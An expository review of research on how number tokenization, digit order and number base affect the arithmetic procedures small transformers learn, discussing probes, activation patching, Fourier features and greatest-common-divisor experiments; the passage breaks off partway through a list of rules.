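# How input encoding and tokenization shape which algorithm a transformer learns

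## What an encoding is and what it means to learn an algorithm

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs the next one. Someone has to write each problem as such a sequence, and there is almost always more than one way to do so. A number can be written as one symbol or as a string of digits, with either the highest or the lowest digit first. A road map can be written as a list of roads or as a list of neighbours for each town. The encoding of a problem consists of the symbols, their order, and the signals that mark their positions. The choice of encoding is mostly a matter of convenience for a person, but it can change which procedure a transformer learns, how far that procedure generalizes beyond the training examples, and where it fails.

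### From text to the next token

A transformer reads and writes symbols called tokens, and a fixed rule called the tokenizer cuts text into them. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes how each token in the vocabulary has an integer ID, which picks out one row of a table of vectors learned in training. Only that row enters the network, and it carries no information about spelling. If "dogs" is a single token, its vector has no built-in connection with the vector for "dog". If the tokenizer cuts the word into "dog" and "s", the network can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to combine the two pieces itself.

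Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of file compression. It starts from single characters, counts the adjacent pairs in a large body of text, makes the most frequent pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models*. The most common pair in the string abcababc is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede.

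Byte-pair encoding builds tokens from strings that are frequent in text, and frequency has little to do with arithmetic, so it splits numbers haphazardly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which gets its own token while 711 does not. Many developers have since overridden the method for numbers, using one of two conventions. In digit-wise tokenization, every digit is its own token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 as examples. In whole-number tokenization, which Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use, a number of up to about three digits is a single token and a longer one is split into chunks.

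Inside the network, each token's vector has its own position and passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions to a running sum, h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). The MLP, a small network of neurons, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Every position produces a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each position's query with the keys and adds to that position a mix of the values, weighted towards the keys that match best. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. In an addition problem, roughly speaking, attention can bring the digits that belong together to the same position, and the MLP can then combine them.

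Attention on its own ignores order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so attention treats 347 and 743 as the same collection of digits. (In language models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, which provides some information about order.) A positional encoding supplies the missing information. It can be a vector added to each token's vector, an adjustment to the attention weights that depends on the distance between two tokens, or a rotation of queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that large language models have adopted the rotation, and that the older added vectors work poorly on sequences longer than those in training.

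A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, from which the program picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again. In training, the network likewise predicts the next token at each position, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The tokenizer therefore also determines how much of the answer the network must compute in a single pass, which is why Baeumel and colleagues regard it as part of the task definition.

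### One sum in four encodings

Baeumel and colleagues use 347 + 231 = 578 as their running example. Here it is in four forms. In the last, the letters c, b and a label the hundreds, tens and units.

| Encoding | Tokens the network reads | Tokens it writes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-wise | 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = | 5 7 8 | 3 |
| Whole-number | 347 + 231 = | 578 | 1 |
| Lowest digit first | 7 4 3 + 1 3 2 = | 8 7 5 | 3 |
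| Digits with position labels | c 3 b 4 a 7 + c 2 b 3 a 1 = | c 5 b 7 a 8 | 6 |

In the digit-wise form, the network must combine digits that are not adjacent. In 347 + 252 = 599, the two hundreds digits are seven and three tokens before the equals sign. After the network writes the 5, the two tens digits are seven and three tokens before that 5. The same distances therefore work for every column, but only while both numbers have three digits. With four-digit numbers, the distances become nine and four. Carries are harder because the network writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit is 3 + 2 = 5 only if nothing carries over from the right. In 347 + 253 = 600, the last input digit is one higher, and the first digit of the answer changes from 5 to 6. The first forward pass must therefore work out whether a carry runs through columns whose results are written later.

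Writing the lowest digit first removes that difficulty without changing the distances. The first pass computes 7 + 1 = 8, and no carry can reach it. Each later pass needs two digits and the carry from the previous column. The network can work out that carry from the previous column's two digits and the result digit already written for them. There is a carry if the two digits add up to more than 9 and none if they add up to less. If they add up to exactly 9, a result digit of 0 means there was a carry and a 9 means there was not. A table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry, covers every column of every sum.

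With whole-number tokens, there are no digits to align. The network looks up two vectors and has to produce 578 in a single step, out of a thousand possible number tokens. The initial vectors don't encode that 347 is one more than 346, or that it ends in 7. The network has to either learn that structure during training or memorize the answers to the 500,500 sums of two whole numbers with a result below 1,000.

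Position labels change how the network looks up digits but not the arithmetic it does with them. After writing the label c, the network must find the digit that follows c in each of the two numbers, however far back it is. Transformers are known to develop a circuit (a set of attention heads and neurons that carries out a particular computation) for very similar lookups. In this induction circuit, as Barez and colleagues describe it, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses the copy to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Labelled addition would need two such matches, one in each number. The carry problem is the same as in the plain digit-wise form, but the sequence is nearly twice as long. Researchers accept this mainly to help models handle inputs longer than those in training.

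### What counts as a learned algorithm

A transformer learns addition when an optimizer adjusts its weights until its answers are correct, so researchers have to infer the procedure it uses. The learned algorithm is the procedure that best accounts for the model's correct answers, its errors, and the effects of interventions on its internals. Correct answers alone are weak evidence for a particular algorithm, since a memorized table and the school method give the same answer to every sum in the table. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation of a model's behavior into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out.

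Errors provide more evidence about which algorithm a model has learned. Singh and Strouse gave an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, which its tokenizer split into groups of three from the left. When the answer had more digits than either of the two numbers, accuracy fell to 8.25 per cent. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth, the start of the second output token, was wrong. The number of carries made no visible difference. A loose recollection of similar sums seems unlikely to fail so consistently at the same digit, and Singh and Strouse take the pattern as a strong hint of some systematic procedure, though they say the mechanism remains unclear. Errors can rule out some candidate procedures, but they can't distinguish between two that fail in the same places.

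Researchers often begin with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity, such as the tens digit of the sum, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain that quantity in a form that a simple readout can extract. This does not show that later layers use the quantity, so Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses and advise against resting causal claims on them. They also recommend a control in which the probe has to learn random labels, because a flexible enough probe can score well by learning the task itself. A poor score from a linear probe does not show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

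Interventions test directly whether a network uses a piece of information. Ablation overwrites part of the network's activity, for instance with zeros or an average value, to see what the network then gets wrong. But this removes everything that part was carrying and can push the network into a state it never normally enters. Activation patching is more selective. For example, we can save the model's activations on 347 + 251, then run it on 347 + 231 with one attention head's output replaced by the saved version. If the answer changes from 578 to 598, that head carries the second number's tens digit, or something computed from it. Because the prompts differ only in that digit, the test can't detect information they share.

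Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying matters. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the patched part is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the answer depends on that part. If either of two heads can supply a digit, restoring one repairs the answer, but breaking one changes nothing. Some networks have backup heads that take over when a main head fails, and in a case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. A patching result also holds only for the kinds of prompt used to produce it.

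Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a case where probes and patching suggest different algorithms. They trained ten-layer transformers to report the digit at position D when a number N is written in another base B. For N = 347, B = 16 and D = 1, the textbook method raises 16 to the power 1, divides 347 by the result, drops the fraction to get 21, and takes the remainder when 21 is divided by 16, which is 5. Three networks with different random starts averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training. At the token holding D, linear probes recovered the power of the base perfectly (an R² of 1.00, meaning the probe explains all the variation) and the quotient nearly perfectly (0.96). These results suggest the textbook method, but untrained networks also scored surprisingly well on the same probes.

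Darade and Thorat then patched what the output positions receive from that token. The answer never changed when the donor prompt differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the networks gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. A quotient depends on all three quantities, so this route carried D, not a quotient. A wider search for the circuit found that N, B and D reach the output along mostly separate paths and are combined late. The patching covers only one route in three small networks, but for that route it contradicts the natural interpretation of the probe results.

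Even interventions may fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. In a network that computed "exactly one of these two inputs is on", they found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms that both passed the causal tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This complicates comparisons between encodings, because two models with different circuits may still be running the same algorithm. A difference between encodings also means little unless it exceeds the difference between two training runs on the same encoding.

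### What a network can express and what training finds

An architecture can express a procedure if some setting of its weights carries it out. Training finds the procedure if the optimizer reaches such a setting from a random start with the available data and time. A successful run proves that the architecture can express a procedure for the task, at least over the range tested, but a failed run may mean only that training didn't find one. In experiments by Baeumel and colleagues, the same four-layer network learned three-digit addition reliably when it wrote its answers digit by digit, but unreliably when it wrote them as whole numbers. Some of the whole-number runs still got nearly every sum right, which shows that the architecture could express a suitable procedure but training often failed to find one.

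A transformer may not learn the algorithm that its encoding seems to suit. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to add four numbers with digit-wise tokens. They mastered the high digits before the low ones, even when the output was reversed to put the lowest digit first, as in the school method. The encoding can also affect the network's internal representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition, one that splits numbers into three-digit tokens and one that makes most numbers single tokens. The network developed Fourier features, which are number representations that repeat with a fixed period, with the three-digit tokens but not with the single tokens. The periods were 2, 5 and 10.

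### Why most of the evidence comes from small models

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of tokenization by swapping the tokenizer of a leading language model, because every row of the vector table belongs to one token of the old vocabulary and all the later layers have adapted to those rows. Comparing two released models is little better. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 also differ in architecture, training data and length of training, any of which could account for a difference in their results. Outsiders can still change the input text. Singh and Strouse put commas into numbers to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group the digits differently, but then needed further experiments with other separators and extra spaces to rule out the commas themselves and the added length as explanations.

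The remaining option is to train from scratch, but Meister (2026) points out in *TokEval* that each new tokenizer means reconfiguring the whole pipeline. Some groups have done this at moderate scale. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer but the same architecture, data sources and starting weights. The models still saw different amounts of text, because each trained on the same number of tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's.

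Scoring such models is also difficult. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depends on the tokenizer, although Meister used it and described it as tokenizer-independent. Even untrained models get different scores, and on English web text the measure favours a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. Small arithmetic tasks largely avoid this problem because an answer is right or wrong however it is tokenized. They also let researchers do things that no production model permits, such as using different tokenizers for the input and the output or repeating a run with ten random starts. But these tasks are small, and Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot predict from their three-digit sums how large the effect would be in practice. The evidence they cite from production models is indirect, because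 each of those models uses a single tokenizer for both input and output.

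## How much of the answer one token must hold

A network that writes 578 as a single token must compute all three digits in one forward pass, while one that writes a token per digit has three passes. Token size also affects the feedback in training. The loss for each output token is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to lower it. Writing 578 as one token gives one loss, −log p(578), while writing it as three digit tokens, lowest digit first, gives three: −log p(8), −log p(7 | 8) and −log p(5 | 8, 7).

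These three losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so the total loss is the same in both versions. Random guessing also has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success in each. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the learning problems still differ because the feedback is divided differently. If a network puts nearly all its probability on 579, its whole-number loss is the same as if it had chosen 123, whereas digit losses would penalize 579 only for the units digit. Training also feeds in the correct earlier digits at each step, so a mistake in the units doesn't affect the feedback on the tens.

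The number of possible outputs is probably not what makes the whole-number version hard. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), small networks learned to predict text byte by byte, with 256 possible outputs. Adding 3,840 output classes that were never correct barely changed the loss (2.264 against 2.259). But a network can learn to always rule out those classes, whereas each of a thousand number tokens is the right answer to some sums, so the network has to decide for each sum which ones to rule out.

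### Separating what the network reads from what it writes

To find out whether input or output tokens matter more, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers with all four combinations of digit-wise and whole-number tokens for input and output. Each network had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and learned to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. All of them had the same vocabulary of the integers from 0 to 999 and three other symbols, but the digit-wise conditions used only the integers from 0 to 9. Numbers had their lowest digit first, so no output digit depended on a later one. For each of the four combinations, the team used three learning rates, six strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and ten random seeds per setting, which made 720 networks in total.

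The training curves show that networks with digit output trained reliably and those with whole-number output did not, regardless of how they read the input. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that output tokenization drives the differences and that input tokenization hardly matters. The table gives the networks' accuracy on 500 held-out sums, averaged over the five best checkpoints (saved states of a network) for each combination of input and output tokenization.

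| Input | Output | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Whole number | Digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Whole number | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim about input. Accuracy is 0.853 when both input and output are whole numbers. Switching only the input to digits raises it to 0.989, and switching only the output raises it to 0.986. Going by this table, using digits for either the input or the output is enough to get the higher accuracy.

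The table covers the best five checkpoints, so it measures how good a network can get, while the curves measure how reliably training gets there. It may well be that output size governs reliability and that either side can be enough to make the best case good. But the curves all come from a learning rate of 0.0001. That rate produced eight of the ten best checkpoints for the two unmixed combinations, whereas all ten of the best for the mixed combinations came from a rate of 0.001. The curves therefore show the mixed networks, on which the whole argument depends, at a rate that wasn't their best.

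Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the highest digit first. For a network that both reads and writes whole numbers, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so the difference between the two results gives an estimate of the noise in the table. The best four checkpoints averaged 0.899 in the repeat, almost five points above the earlier 0.853. With digit input and whole-number output, the repeat averaged 0.957. Digit input therefore had an advantage in both experiments, about 14 points in the first and 6 in the repeat.

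The errors suggest why digit input helps. The all-whole-number networks got the units digit right in 85.7 per cent of sums and the whole answer right in 85.3 per cent, so nearly every failure included a wrong units digit. Such a network can estimate the size of the answer well and still be slightly off. A network that reads digits receives the 7 of 347 and the 1 of 231 as separate tokens, whereas whole-number tokens don't show the individual digits.

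Outputting a whole number at once may be hard because the model must produce every digit in a single pass and because it gets a single loss for the whole number. The system in *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has only the first difficulty. It writes a number in one pass, but reads each digit from its own pair of values in the last layer and gives each digit its own loss. In addition of six-digit decimals, a network trained from scratch reached 99 per cent accuracy with 6,400 examples, while networks with digit-wise or ordinary subword tokens needed 409,600. A single pass is evidently no great obstacle if every digit gets separate feedback. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate losses, because the system also represents input numbers as points on circles, one circle per digit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025)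 points out that addition is computationally trivial in that form.

*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested input and output tokens separately in a different setting. It trained GPT-2 models to generate strings from a formal grammar with three characters. Input tokens that each covered three characters helped models of every size. Predicting three characters at once helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million. On ordinary text, an input vocabulary 128 times larger let a model with 400 million parameters match the training loss of one with a billion. The large input tokens overlapped, with one ending at every character, so they added context without hiding boundaries the way a single token for 347 does. The output result fits Baeumel and colleagues' account and suggests that predicting several characters at once harms larger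 networks less. The input result makes it unlikely that input tokens matter little in general.

### Digits that are not due yet

If training rewards only the current token, a network that outputs an answer digit by digit should gain little from computing later digits in advance. Baeumel and colleagues call this the minimal computation hypothesis. They tested it with linear probes at the equals sign, where the network has processed the whole problem but produced none of the answer. At each layer, they used separate probes to predict the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

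In the networks that wrote the answer digit by digit, lowest first, the probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In the networks that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. This second result is nearly inevitable, because a network has to compute all three digits before it can write 578 as one token. But in the networks that both read and wrote whole numbers, a linear probe could only partly read the units digit, and a small nonlinear probe did much better. A circular probe, which looks for digits arranged around a circle, failed on those networks but succeeded on the ones that read digits and wrote whole numbers. So the input tokens affected how the network represented the answer.

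The hypothesis also needs qualifying because later positions can attend to the equals sign, so the losses on the second and third digits reach the activations there through attention. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured the effect of this indirect feedback in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. One of their tasks required early positions to store information that was useless for predicting the next token but necessary at later positions. When they blocked the feedback through attention, two-layer networks could not learn the task. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, the same feedback helped build a record of squares that had no bearing on the next move. The near-chance scores in the addition experiment therefore reflect a task where each later pass can easily work out its own digit, and don't follow from the loss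 alone.

With the highest digit first, the first pass has to allow for carries. In this version, the networks that wrote digits still got every test sum right, and the probes could now read some of the later digits:

| Input (output in digits) | Second digit, lowest first | Second digit, highest first | Third digit, lowest first | Third digit, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
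| Whole number | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a network might hold information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is irrelevant to the current token but useful for later ones. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the information it needs for the current token also helps with later ones. Baeumel and colleagues favour the second explanation here, because the network needs the carry to get the first digit right.

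But knowing only whether a column carries would not produce scores this high. If every digit is equally likely, guessing 0 if the column carries and 9 if it doesn't gives the correct result digit 19 per cent of the time. The digit-input networks score somewhat above that, while the whole-number-input networks score far above it and seem to compute much of the full sum before writing anything. Perhaps they determine the carry by estimating the total, since their input has no separate columns to check. Both kinds of network had the same output tokens and the same losses, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.69 comes from the input.

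### Comparisons that leave token size out

If token size changes the task, comparing models with different token sizes on arithmetic partly compares two tasks. Baeumel and colleagues checked how often researchers account for this. They collected papers from four language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) in 2024 and 2025 whose titles contained "math", "number", "arithmetic" or a similar word, and kept the 120 that tested language models on numerical problems. Only 11 mentioned how the models tokenize numbers, and none of those treated tokenization as a matter of output. Another 83 (69 per cent) compared digit-wise with multi-digit models without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 used only one kind and 6 included a model whose tokenizer is not public.

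Widely used models still differ in whether they give each digit its own token or group digits together. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that such models also use different circuits for arithmetic than digit-wise models do.

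The survey doesn't show how many of the 83 comparisons would have come out differently. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect could be negligible in some and decisive in others. Their argument covers ordinary next-token training, but not training that rewards a complete solution or models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, both of which are now common. A model that adds column by column in its written steps never has to produce a large sum in one pass, whatever its tokenizer. Still, reporting the tokenizer takes only a sentence, and without that information readers can't judge whether the tokenizer affected a comparison.

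### Periodic features in number vectors

The all-whole-number networks were weakest on the units digit. Large language models address this by representing numbers with Fourier features. A Fourier feature with period T represents a number n by the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), a point on a circle that repeats every T steps. With T = 10, all numbers ending in 7 share a point. With T = 2, the circle separates odd numbers from even ones. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles. A long period such as 1,000 gives a number's rough size but puts neighbours such as 577 and 578 at almost the same point, so short periods are needed to distinguish them.

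Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2-XL and several other models. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, each a single token, until it got 99.74 per cent right. Filtering the short periods out of its activations cut accuracy to 27 per cent, and filtering out the long ones cut it to 6 per cent. The errors suggest that short periods help determine the last digit and long periods the approximate size of the answer. Removing short periods from the attention layers gave answers that were off by less than 6, while removing long periods from the MLP layers gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit.

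Other groups have found similar patterns in other models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports clear periodicity and some non-periodic components in the first layer of GPT-J. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes circular probes that recover numbers digit by digit and make no errors on the validation set at the best layer of Mistral 7B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result to six models reading numbers in ordinary sentences. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a Llama model, starting at about the layer where it begins to compute a sum.

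A network learns single-token addition much more easily if it has Fourier features from the start. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no Fourier features and reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 53.95 per cent. They then gave GPT-2-small the number vectors of a pretrained model, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch. It got every test sum right with all five random seeds. The answer was still one token with one loss, so the size of the output token can't be the whole difficulty. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the pretrained vectors help with reading, writing or both.

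### When a remainder is readable

Researchers usually detect Fourier features by taking the vectors of the tokens 0 to 999 in order and computing how strongly they vary at each frequency. A spike at frequency 1/10 means that something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues prove that such a spike doesn't guarantee that the network can distinguish numbers by their remainders when divided by 10.

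Suppose we group the numbers by their remainder on division by T and average the vectors in each group. Let Φ_T be the total strength of the spikes at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Then Φ_T divided by the number of tokens equals the variance of the group averages. If Φ_T is zero, the averages are equal and a probe such as logistic regression cannot learn to predict the remainder from the vectors, so in this sense a spike is necessary. The theorem goes slightly too far by ruling out every linear probe. For example, if the numbers 0 to 3 have the one-dimensional vectors 0, −1, 0 and 1, the odd and even averages are equal, yet a rule that labels everything above 0.5 as odd gets three of the four right. But no linear probe can get all of them right unless the averages differ.

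A spike is not sufficient, because the numbers in each group may be scattered widely around their average. The proof uses vectors with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

Here A moves the groups apart and alone determines Φ_T, while B spreads out the members of each group. With T = 10 and the numbers 0 to 999, a tiny B gives ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. If B is more than nine times A, the numbers line up in their usual order. The spike is equally high in both cases, but in the second a linear probe with ten classes can't exceed 10.9 per cent accuracy, because it can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and within a long stretch every last digit is about equally common.

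The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures of roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on the same ten billion tokens of text. They scored probes with Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), expressed as a percentage, so chance is 0 and a perfect probe is 100. For remainders on division by 10, the best transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward, had a larger Φ_10 than the transformer but scored at chance. Its periodic signal lay in directions where the vectors within each group also varied a lot. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

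Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw that kept these frequencies, a transformer trained on the result developed the usual spikes, but the numbers' remainders couldn't be read from it. It also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition more slowly afterwards than a transformer trained on the original text. The contexts in which numbers appear therefore provide something useful that the frequencies don't.

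### Why several tokens make addition wrap around

Networks trained only on addition never see ordinary text, so any periodic structure must come from the task. Fu and colleagues argue that the tokenizer decides whether the task provides it. Take 412,650,893 + 205,471,384 = 618,122,277, with three digits to a token. The last pair of tokens gives 893 + 384 = 1,277, but the last output token has to be 277, and the 1 carries over. The middle token is 650 + 471 + 1 = 1,122, which becomes 122 with another carry, and the first is 412 + 205 + 1 = 618. Numbering the tokens from the right, starting at 0, each one satisfies

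c_i = (a_i + b_i + k_i) mod 1000

where k_i is the incoming carry, either 0 or 1, and k_0 = 0. The next carry is 1 if the sum in brackets reaches 1,000.

This makes some periods far more useful than others. In a feature with period 10, the sum 1,277 and the token 277 are at the same point because both end in 7. In a feature with period 7, they are at different points because 1,277 leaves a remainder of 3 and 277 a remainder of 4. Dropping the thousand leaves the point unchanged only for periods that divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. The networks in the experiment also used the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, so training them to output correct remainders directly shaped the number vectors.

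When both numbers and their sum fit in one token, the sum never wraps around. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 412 + 205 = 617 are true modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus. A network can therefore use any period, a straight number line or memorization, and the training examples don't favour a period that fits the decimal system.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on both versions, using two optimizers (AdamW and Muon) and two random seeds for each. On addition of numbers with up to nine digits, all the runs learned smoothly and developed sharp spikes at the expected periods, and probes could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. On three-digit addition with single tokens, the spikes differed between optimizers and seeds, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed produced a network that generalized to new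 sums after a long period of memorization, while the other seed's network failed to generalize. A network can therefore learn single-token addition without linearly readable decimal remainders in its number vectors. A circular probe for the last digit was right 84 per cent of the time on vectors from nine-digit training and 11 per cent of the time on vectors from three-digit training.

This agrees with the results of Baeumel and colleagues for networks with whole-number input and output, which learned nearly the same task unreliably and on which circular probes also failed. The group's networks with digit input and whole-number output fit the account less well, because circular probes could read the digits of each sum even though it was also a single token that never wrapped around. Adding the units digits 7 and 6 to get a 3 is addition modulo 10, so digit tokens in the input may lead a network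 to learn periodic features even when the output doesn't require them.

### Too few problems, or too many tokens?

The nine-digit and three-digit experiments differ in the supply of problems as well as in wraparound. Only about 500,000 three-digit problems have a sum below 1,000, and the networks went through all the training examples roughly a thousand times. The supply of nine-digit problems is practically unlimited. A network that sees the same sums repeatedly may memorize them, which could explain the missing features even if tokenization played no part.

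The six-digit comparison in an appendix to *Convergent Evolution* addresses this objection. The Fourier features appeared with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens. Both cases used the same problems, and there were far too many to memorize. A shortage of distinct problems therefore can't explain that difference, and it is less likely to be the main explanation for the three-digit result.

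However, the control also changes how often the model sees each token. A tokenizer that gives most six-digit numbers their own token needs about a million tokens, so each appears in training thousands of times less often than a three-digit token would. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this frequency is what matters. They trained models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same sums with one, two or three digits per token. When trained from scratch, the models with single-digit tokens consistently needed the least data, which they attribute to each digit token occurring at least ten times as often as the larger ones. When they started from pretrained models, the three versions performed about equally well on addition, perhaps because those models had already learned good vectors for the larger tokens.

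The appendix reports spikes and probe scores for the six-digit networks but not accuracy, so it's unclear whether the million-token version learned to add. If it didn't, the missing features might only mean that training failed. A cleaner test would keep the vocabulary and the number of problems fixed and change only whether sums wrap, for example by comparing networks trained on single-token addition modulo 1,000 with networks trained on ordinary single-token addition of the same thousand numbers.

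Fu and colleagues varied the wraparound point in another way, by training on six-digit addition in different number bases. The probes could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore depend on how the numbers are written and are not built into transformers. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes could not read any remainders.

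Their explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem. The last digit of a decimal number is determined by its remainders on division by 2 and by 5, so a network can add each remainder separately and combine the results. The same works for 15, with 3 and 5. But 16 is a power of a single prime, so it can't be split into independent parts this way. This is plausible, but the wraparound argument alone would imply a different result. Periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16 all survive wrapping at 16, just as 2, 5 and 10 survive wrapping at 1,000, yet the network learned none of the first four in readable form. Wraparound seems to determine which periods are safe to use, while something else, possibly the option of splitting the problem, determines whether training finds them. The evidence for that second part is thin, because it comes from only three bases, with one failure among them.

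## The number base and the tests it makes easy

In *Convergent Evolution*, the number base determined which periodic features a network developed while learning addition. In other tasks, the base also affects which answers a network gets right, because it determines which properties of a number depend only on its last digits and which depend on all of them. A decimal number is a multiple of ten plus its last digit, so the last digit alone determines whether the number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. The last two digits determine divisibility by 4 and 25, which divide 100. Divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. In base 30, the last digit determines divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. In base 11, it determines only divisibility by 11, and whether a number is odd or even depends on every digit.

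### Greatest common divisors

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to read two whole numbers up to a million and write the largest number that divides both, which is 40 for 160 and 120. The networks read and wrote numbers in the same base, with one token per digit and the highest digit first, and saw new examples throughout training.

Each network was tested on two sets of number pairs. The first set was random, and a high score on it means little because about 61 per cent of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1. The second set had about a thousand pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100, and the score was how many of those 100 divisors the network got right. The table shows the best of six runs for each base, and its last column gives the prediction from the three rules described next.

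| Base | Primes dividing the base | Divisors correct (of 100) | Accuracy on random pairs (%) | Accuracy if the rules hold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8 | 97.0 |

The base-30 network is accurate on most random pairs, but it gets only 27 of the hundred divisors right. Making the network bigger barely helps. Its accuracy was 93.3 per cent with under 300,000 parameters and 93.4 per cent with 714 million. Two older types of network, both recurrent, gave similar results, so the pattern isn't peculiar to transformers.

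Charton found that three rules account for almost every output:

1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
2. The answer is correct only if that divisor is a product of primes that divide the base. In base 10, the correct answers are the products of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with one from 1, 5 and 25.
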